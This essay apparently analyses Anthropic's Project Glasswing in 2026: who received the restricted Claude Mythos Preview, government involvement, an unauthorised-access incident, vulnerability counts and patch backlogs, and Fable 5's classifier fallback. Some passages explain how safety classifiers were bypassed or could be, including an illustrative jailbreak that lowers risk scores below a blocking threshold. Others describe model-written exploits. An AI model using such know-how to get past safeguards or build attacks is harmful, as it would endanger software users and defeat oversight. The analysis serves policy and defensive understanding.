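The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, if the race has no deadline. The second is the chance that either of these has happened by the public release. Suppose defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers take three months (λ = 4). A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, and an endless window would not do noticeably better. Commey's baseline assumptions are that defenders take about five months and attackers just over a year. With these, the formula gives a chance of success of about 33% for a 63-day window and 70% for a one-year window.

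Nobody has measured these rates for real attackers. The closest public evidence is about models rather than people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The 24-week window from the game is about five and a half months, so a rival without early access could plausibly catch up before it ends.

Commey also considers defenders outside the programme, who need a substitute for the restricted model as much as attackers do. A state can steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, options a small hospital usually lacks. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than these defenders do, restricting the model gives those attackers an advantage. Restriction can still be the right choice, because it also stops many less capable attackers who would use the model only if it were easy to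 get.

Giving defenders the first turn looks less dominant when these effects are included. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Early access followed by publishing the weights was best in 31% of them, and publishing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 44%. These shares are not probabilities either, and they changed considerably when the range of assumptions changed. But they are a reason to doubt that the 80–95% from the game supports early access in general.

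Commey recommends tying the length of an early-access window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of important open-source components covered, and reviewing it when a rival releases a comparable model. This is better than a fixed date, which could pass before anyone has fixed any vulnerabilities. The window would still need a maximum length, because otherwise the slowest maintainer could delay the release indefinitely.

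### Early evidence from Glasswing

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tested the idea by using public records of software flaws to compare 13 Glasswing firms with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from the model. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from a starting level of 1.4%.

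That fall does not show that attackers lost anything, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose a firm used to disclose 1,000 flaws, of which attackers exploited 14, and now discloses 2,500, of which they still exploit 14. The share falls from 1.4% to under 0.6%. The result is nonetheless useful evidence against the fear that publishing so many more flaws would help attackers. Mosk considers the pattern consistent with defenders finding flaws that attackers had not yet found. But data on exploitation in the first month cannot show whether attackers would have found those flaws later with an equally capable model.

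The comparison has other weaknesses. Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that those rules or their effects had changed around the launch. He could see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them, so the comparison leaves out the last part of D.

Independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos, responded by shifting towards code from firms outside the programme. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Some firms without access to the model therefore got more help from human researchers.

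## Project Glasswing: who received Claude Mythos Preview and on what terms

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, they found that the model could by itself discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on the model, gives these abilities as the main reason for not releasing it to the public.

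Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits for the Firefox browser. In earlier work with Firefox's maker, Mozilla, Opus 4.6 had built working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of Firefox crashes, with five attempts at each, and asked for an exploit that could copy a secret file. The model succeeded very reliably, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has broken into part of the browser. The result is good evidence of a large improvement in skill, but it does not show that the model could take over an up-to-date Firefox.

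Outside testers also saw Mythos Preview complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours. The network had weak defences, and the model failed a similar exercise that imitated industrial control systems.

Anthropic says in a footnote that its decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, which it judged to be still low. The policy therefore offered no obvious test for when to lift the restriction.

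Before releasing a model with strong cyber abilities to the general public, Anthropic wanted safeguards that would block requests that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm. In many or most cases, the safeguards would also block requests to develop exploits. Anthropic did not plan a similar block on ordinary searches for flaws.

### Members, money and terms

Anthropic named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but Anthropic did not name them. Some disclosed their own access, including Akamai, an internet infrastructure company.

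Anthropic promised members up to $100 million in usage credits. After the research preview, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. At those prices, a scan in which the model read 10 million tokens and wrote 1 million would cost $375, so the full $100 million would cover about 267,000 such scans. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since they were for its own product.

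Anthropic donated $4 million in cash for open-source security. The security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF received $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. The $4 million would come to less than $800 for each of the 5,087 open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by November, and that would have to cover everything from checking the report to shipping the patch.

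Members could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for vulnerabilities, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks on their own systems).

Anthropic monitored use with classifiers that sorted risky requests into three groups. "Prohibited use" covered work such as writing worms, "high risk dual use" covered exploit development, and "dual use" covered common tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers did not block requests from Glasswing members, because Anthropic thought the group small and trusted enough to work without interruptions. If a member's employee tried to use the model for an attack, monitoring might reveal it afterwards, but only the model's trained refusals could stop the request at the time.

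The agreements also contained confidentiality terms. In May, Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that these terms prevented members from warning others about flaws they had found, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He wanted a large hospital with access, for example, to be able to alert smaller hospitals that ran similar software. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement and that partners had asked for the protections, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Techzine reports that partners had not wanted to become targets for attackers.

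Both accounts could be true, since a term that members requested can still stop them from sharing. In mid-May Anthropic began telling members that they could disclose their membership and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure standards. Members still did not have to share, so the smaller hospital depended on the larger one's willingness to do so.

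### How Anthropic chose the members

Anthropic published its general priorities for access but not a procedure. At the launch, it described the members as organisations responsible for critical software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) listed as priorities internet-critical companies and open-source maintainers whose software and services affect hundreds of millions of users. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source. The launch announcement gave no application route for other organisations, and AWS customers could use the model only if they were already on an allow-list.

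On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries with little representation in the first group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The common test was whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic.

Anthropic estimated that, for "most" members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it did not explain how it had counted them. The announcement also gives no way to rank harms of different severity. For example, a flaw in a common code library might expose 100 million people to a minor data leak, while a flaw in a water company's controls might leave one million without safe water. The announcement does not name the new members or list the security requirements they had to meet. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports,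 citing sources, that they included Netskope and Rubrik, which specialise in cloud security and data management.

An outsider therefore could not check whether Anthropic had applied its criteria consistently, or find out why it had passed over a particular organisation. Keeping the names secret is defensible, because attackers could use a membership list to identify companies that may hold details of unpatched flaws. It is less clear how publishing a scoring method or offering an appeals process would help attackers.

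### The US government's part

Anthropic discussed the model with US officials before launching Glasswing. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that, by mid-April, federal agencies were asking to join and the White House was discussing terms with the company. This was awkward because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that at least two federal bodies were nonetheless among the early members.

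Later that month, the White House opposed a plan to admit about 70 more organisations, as Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives the intended total as 120. Officials reportedly feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's use. Anthropic denied this and told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

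The June expansion was twice as large as the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government beforehand, but did not say whether officials had approved each member. Shortly after SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, joined, the White House asked Anthropic to remove it, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware. SK Telecom had only seven employees in China and about $1.9 million in revenue there in 2024, so the concern was apparently about its parent, SK Group, which has large Chinese interests. SK Telecom denied having any ties to China, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*.

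On 12 June the government went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, but not its other models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick permitted access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions listed in an annex to his letter, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after four days in which its list had determined which outside organisations could use Anthropic's strongest model.

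These events complicate the objection that a private firm was choosing who could defend itself. Anthropic picked the members, but by June the US government could have one removed on request. Government involvement gives the choice some public authority, and officials may know things about a foreign company that Anthropic cannot. But according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated the end of the June restrictions privately. Foreign governments had no say, and European officials and other US allies told Semafor they were frustrated by their new dependence on Washington.

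At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually take over such work. Such a body would resemble the neutral board that researchers recommended in 2021 for deciding who gets early access to large models. In October, however, Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move to a verification programme that the company runs itself.

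### Who was left out

The launch partners were mostly very large companies. ABI Research, a market research firm, accepts that starting with such companies is practical, because flaws in their products threaten the most people, but argues that it strengthens their existing advantages. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, could use Mythos Preview to improve their security products at least two months before a rival that joined in June, and a rival that never joined had to use weaker models. The companies most clearly at a disadvantage were competitors of Glasswing members. Anthropic did not exclude its own competitors as a rule, since Google and Microsoft were both launch partners.

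Admitting everyone would have been unwise because the programme's classifiers did not block attacks. To help firms outside the programme, Anthropic could have admitted several firms from each market, or required members to share useful methods with their rivals. Members agreed to share information and best practices where they could, but only with each other. OpenAI chose a tiered scheme that it said could reach organisations as small as local water utilities.

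Volunteers who maintained small open-source projects had a different problem, because members and Anthropic could use the model to find flaws in their code and send them reports that they might have to check without the model. The donations and the Claude for Open Source programme partly addressed this. But access alone would not give volunteers more time, so many maintainers may have benefited more from money and ready-made patches than from membership.

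Anthropic's emphasis on the number of people affected also disadvantaged small countries and many poor ones. A power company that serves every home in a country of 10 million people is vital to that country, but it serves far fewer than 100 million people. Fortune (2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access by mid-June, and Anthropic said it intended to expand much further.

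The best defence of Anthropic is that people outside the programme also benefit from it. When a member fixes a flaw in Linux, the fix protects a bank in New York and also a clinic in Malawi, once someone at the clinic installs it. This is a strong argument for starting with widely shared software, but it does not apply to the clinic's own patient database, which a local contractor may have written and no Glasswing member has a reason to scan.

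### Publicity and sales

Gizmodo compared the announcement with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which was selling a competing product, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Anthropic did benefit commercially from worldwide attention for a model that few people could test, and the credits introduced some of the world's largest companies to a product they would later have to pay for.

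But a restriction can be good for business and still be justified. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it did not know what the model would do, whereas Anthropic had found specific flaws that attackers could use. Outsiders could check some of this evidence. OpenBSD's maintainers patched the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and Mozilla confirmed that it had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with the model's help. Commercial motives are a better reason to question how long the restriction lasted than whether it was justified.

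### Unauthorised access

A few outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg revealed this two weeks later. The group had used the model regularly since gaining access, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic investigated and said it had found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

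The group used the hosted model and had no copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its report. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model. That is a guess, because a contractor's access and a lucky search for a web address are weak evidence of what Chinese intelligence has done.

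His argument about numbers is stronger. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in over some period. The chance that at least one does so is about 40% with 50 members (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the calculation illustrates why Anthropic would want new members to meet security requirements before receiving the model.

The known leak, however, came through one of Anthropic's own vendors, so a smaller membership might not have prevented it. Misuse monitoring was also poorly suited to catching this group, because its classifiers looked for dangerous cyber requests and would have had little to flag if users avoided them. To find these users, Anthropic needed to check who was using each account as well as what they asked.

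## What Glasswing found and how much was fixed

Anthropic published its first results from Project Glasswing on 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch. The results covered members' searches for flaws in their own software and Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Outsiders can check a fair amount of the open-source work but very little of the members' work.

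### Flaws in the members' own software

After a month, most members had each found hundreds of flaws rated high or critical, the top two of four severity ratings, and together they had found more than 10,000, according to Anthropic. Several members said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

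The 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Mozilla's Firefox browser are firmer evidence, because Mozilla fixed them all in one version, Firefox 150. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks earlier in the year. The better model may not account for all of the twelvefold increase, since Anthropic does not say how long Mozilla ran Mythos Preview or how much staff time and computing went into each search.

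For most other members, Anthropic did not publish how many flaws were fixed or who rated their severity. Who rated them matters because, in the open-source scan, people who checked the model's work often lowered its severity ratings.

Some members' software updates give indirect evidence of how much was fixed. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by November, compared with an average of about 100 a month the year before. Hackaday credits AI tools in general for the increase, and nobody outside Microsoft can say how much of it came from Mythos.

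### The open-source scan

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, and it had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, then checked 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They reproduced each problem and rated its severity again. Of the findings checked, 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, and 1,094 (62.4%) were real flaws that the reviewers also rated high or critical. The other 493 real flaws (28.1% of the findings checked) were less serious than the model had said.

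From this, Anthropic estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws (62.4% of 6,202 is about 3,870). The estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. Anthropic prioritises the most severe findings, so if the firms received the most convincing ones first, a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed as serious flaws.

One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that let an attacker forge the certificate a website uses to prove its identity. An attacker could have used it to make a fake bank site look legitimate. The maintainers have patched the flaw.

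Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers by 22 May, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. The 530 included some flaws outside the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for an outside check. Anthropic had sent them 1,129 such findings, of which Claude rated 175 high or critical. When nobody else had rated one of these flaws, Anthropic used Claude's rating to decide whether to count it in the 530. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

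The dashboard published with the update counted flaws of every severity. According to a message sent to a security mailing list at the time, it showed that 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 projects and 97 had been patched.

| Open-source scan, 22 May 2026 | High or critical | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 |
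| Patched | 75 | 97 |

The 1,587 in the first column includes flaws that turned out to be less serious than the model thought.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%, which is the best measure of how they were coping. The 75 patches were only 1.2% of the 6,202 candidates, but that figure also reflects how slowly Anthropic and the outside firms were checking and reporting findings. Neither percentage covers the members' 10,000 flaws, which were in different software and came with no count of patches.

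News reports mixed these numbers up. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* said that the members' 10,000 flaws were in the 1,000 open-source projects and that only 97 of them had patches. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* divided the 97 patches by the 1,094 confirmed serious flaws and got "less than 9%", although the 97 included patches for minor flaws. These mistakes were easy to make because Anthropic's post opened with the 10,000, discussed serious open-source flaws in the text, and showed flaws of all severities in a chart.

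### Why there were so few patches

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of known fixes. Most of the reports were recent, so maintainers still had time in the 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic could have missed those fixes. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched. Because 455 of the 530 flaws were still open, the final average was likely to be longer.

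Getting a flaw report to someone with time to act on it can take longer than writing the patch. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. These customers could change the code themselves, whereas a report of an open-source flaw usually had to pass from Anthropic to an outside firm and then to a volunteer with other work to do. Anthropic does not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were.

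Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws roughly tripled and the number of known patches rose more than sixfold, so the share of reported flaws known to be patched doubled from 6% to 12%. But the backlog also grew, because over those 164 days Claude models produced an average of 91 new candidate flaws a day, while Anthropic reported 21 and maintainers patched 3.

Much of the backlog had not reached the maintainers. According to Anthropic, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by this route. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or flaws that someone had already reported. Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them, so the backlog cannot be blamed entirely on slow maintainers.

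In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the company had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified findings to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. Maintainers learn about flaws sooner this way, but they have to do the checking that the outside firms used to do.

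A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is an example of the patch gap. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported the flaw, which an attacker could trigger over the internet without logging in. The kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but on 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many of the world's servers, still listed their versions as vulnerable, according to an earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The dashboard counts a flaw as patched at this stage. Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted connections through the affected networking feature and saw signs that someone was already searching for vulnerable ones.

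### VulnCheck's audits

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding's hash and status. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and his September article ends with an advertisement for that data, so his harsher conclusions call for caution, but anyone can repeat his counts.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September the ledger had 2,736 entries, out of 26,153 candidates that Claude had produced by then. The ledger marked 202 as fixed, while the dashboard showed 421 patches. By November, the ledger's count had risen only to 217, while the dashboard's had risen to 629.

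Anthropic's usual wait between a patch and publication could explain part of the difference in September. But that wait was at most 45 days, so nearly all of the 421 patches should have been public by November. Either the ledger is out of date or the dashboard counts patches that the ledger leaves out. Until Anthropic reconciles the two, the share of reported flaws with a patch could be between about 4% and 12%. Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates in November, which gives 0.6%, but most of those candidates had never reached a maintainer.

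His comparison of severity ratings is more useful. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. So the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's serious ratings (51.3 ÷ 91.5). The outside firms confirmed a similar share, 62%, in May, though they judged a different sample. Readers should probably subtract about 40% from any count of serious flaws based only on Claude's ratings. Anthropic seems to accept that maintainers are the better judges, since its disclosure policy generally defers to them in disagreements about severity.

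Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were true positives, because the November ledger listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. But the ledger counts and the true-positive rate measure different things. By Anthropic's definition, a second report of a real flaw is still a true positive, and so is a flaw that the maintainer does not intend to fix. An entry can also count as withdrawn just because someone edited its details and gave it a new hash. The 94.2% rate is good evidence that Claude rarely invents flaws, but it does not measure how many reports were new or useful to a maintainer. Many were neither, and in November Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering that a large number were duplicates of its own findings.

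### What curl's maintainer received

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer tool included in every smartphone and most other connected devices. He accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but after weeks of delay, someone else ran the scan and sent him the report.

The Mythos report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says his team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the other was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", but said it might do much better on other code.

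Curl was a hard test because other AI tools had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, which had already removed the easier bugs. Mythos's lower count therefore does not show that it is worse than those tools. But Mythos did not find all the remaining bugs either. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the version of curl due on 14 October fixed 22 more vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward. Some of these may have been in code that the project added after the May scan.

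In November the curl project tried OSS Scanner and received 45 vulnerability reports in one email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team found that five reports described vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 described ordinary bugs, three did not describe a bug, and one was completely wrong. The wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Anthropic does not say which model the service uses, so the reports may not have come from Mythos.

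All but four of these reports identified a real problem, but 80% were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Some of the difference arose because curl had become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Stenberg found the reports too long, and turning them into fixes usually required human work. He said it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

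### The missing details

Security expert Bruce Schneier found the May results hard to interpret. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

Anthropic withheld the details to keep them from attackers, which is the usual reason in coordinated disclosure and a good one for keeping a flaw's location secret. It promised to publish much more once patches were widely installed. By November it had published details of flaws in projects such as OpenSSL, FreeBSD and LibreOffice, so outsiders can now inspect part of the open-source work.

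The argument is weaker for the 10,000 flaws the members found. Anthropic could have published how many the members had fixed, how many a person had checked, and how the severity ratings had changed, without saying where any flaw was. Outsiders have little chance of working this out from public records. In April VulnCheck searched the CVE catalogue, the main public register of software flaws, and found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly credited Glasswing.

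### Whether weaker models find the same flaws

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, the restriction gave defenders less of a head start than it seemed to.

The best-known test came from Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that sells a competing service for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort used a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured at the launch. The flaw let an attacker take over a machine through its file-sharing service. Fort isolated the faulty function, gave it to eight cheaper models with an explanation of how the system used it, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, only one small open-weight model identified the full chain of errors, and another classified the code as safe.

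A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the function had been fixed. Fort gave six models the old and fixed versions of the function, three times each. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but only one cleared the fixed code every time, and three got it wrong in all three attempts. This considerably weakens the original result, since a model that called every function faulty would also have found the flaw. In a codebase with 35,000 files, wrongly flagging one file in a hundred would produce 350 false alarms.

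Fort did not claim that the models could have found the flaw unaided in the full codebase, but people often cited his test as if he had. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this criticism and describes another test, in which the security company Semgrep gave models better tools and told them which files to search.

In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, Fort built a simple scanner that examines each file separately and then asks the model to challenge its own findings. He gave it the entire 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. All six models found the flaw in at least one of three runs, and five always cleared the patched version. This is much stronger evidence than the first test, although Fort still chose the file.

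Fort argues that the choice makes no difference, because the scanner treats every file the same way. That is true of detection, but someone also has to notice the right finding among all the others. When Fort scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with one of OpenAI's smallest models, hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. His team closely reviewed only the top 30 to 40, so they would have missed a flaw that ranked 200th. The scan did find real bugs that nobody had reported, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. All the computing for the project cost less than $100. So a cheap model can find some unknown flaws in a whole codebase, but the test did not show that it would find the ones Mythos found. Fort himself says the scanner would miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had discovered.

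Others tried to repeat the work. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, but another run changed that conclusion, so a single failed run is poor evidence that a model cannot find something. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports reproducing the published findings with ordinary commercial models and custom software for directing them. However, anyone who reproduces a known flaw has the advantage of knowing that it exists, and can keep adjusting their method until it appears.

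Counting new discoveries avoids this problem. AISLE says that it and Anthropic each received credit for three FreeBSD security advisories in roughly the same period. This comparison is fairer because FreeBSD's developers decided what deserved an advisory, but three each is a small sample and the two companies may not have searched equally hard.

Weaker models are worse at building attacks. The full FreeBSD attack was too large for a single network request, so Mythos split it across 15. None of the models Fort tested produced this solution, although several produced alternatives that he did not test. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks, including the one it had failed before the launch. The restriction therefore probably gave defenders more of a head start against new exploits than against the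 discovery of flaws.

### Attacks prevented

There is strong evidence that Claude found thousands of real flaws, faster than people could check, report and patch them. The evidence does not show how many attacks this prevented. The only prevented attack in Anthropic's May update was a fraudulent $1.5 million bank transfer, which a member bank stopped with the model's help. The criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, so the case did not involve finding flaws in code.

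Attackers never exploit most software flaws. Of about 95,000 flaws added to the CVE catalogue in 2026 by mid-November, only around 200 appeared on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited, according to Hackaday. At that rate, about one of the 629 patched open-source flaws would have ended up on the list. The number that attackers would have exploited could be much higher, because the list omits undetected attacks and Anthropic concentrated on widely used software. But with numbers this small, even a very successful programme might not visibly change the number of flaws on the list.

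Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 show many more published flaws than a year earlier but no growth in the number exploited. He takes this as a sign of hype. It could also mean that defenders fixed dangerous flaws in time, or that attackers had enough old flaws to use. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know what would have happened to similar software without Glasswing.

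Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms is the best evidence so far, and he found no change in the number of exploited flaws. Anthropic could produce better evidence by scanning comparable open-source projects in random order and recording attacks on those not yet scanned. Because attacks are rare, the study would need very many projects and perhaps several years.

Measuring how often other people find the same flaws would be quicker. The ledger records when Anthropic committed to each finding, so researchers could later check how many someone else had reported first. If that happened often, attackers could probably have found many of the flaws too, and patching them would have been more valuable.

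Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's disclosure ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June he described an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had reported and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). The developers of OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote servers, have also several times seen researchers independently find flaws that AI tools had already identified. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

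## Claude Fable 5: from restricted preview to public release

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 had the cyber safeguards lifted and was available only to organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected them to find it comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger. Both new models cost 60% less than the preview.

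### How the fallback works

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens if someone seems to be collecting answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic worries that a model trained this way could have similar abilities and no safeguards.

Suppose a programmer builds an online shop with Fable 5, then asks for an attack that would prove the login page is weak. Opus 4.8 takes over for that last request, though it has its own safeguards and may still decline. This handoff is usually better for an honest user than a flat refusal. An attacker gains very little from it, because Opus 4.8 was already available to the public.

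Anthropic said this fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions. That is an average over all users, most of whom never do security work. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt all of them and the total could still be under 5%.

The classifiers are one of several layers of protection. Anthropic also trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, and uses the data it keeps for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

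### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin" and says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers are also meant to block ambiguous requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities, and clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits.

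The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for risk and blocks everything above 40. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points would get an answer to a debugging question that had scored 50. A request for an exploit that had scored 80 would still score 60, and the classifier would block it. If the threshold were 65, the same jailbreak would get the exploit. (These numbers are invented, and real classifiers may not work with a single score.)

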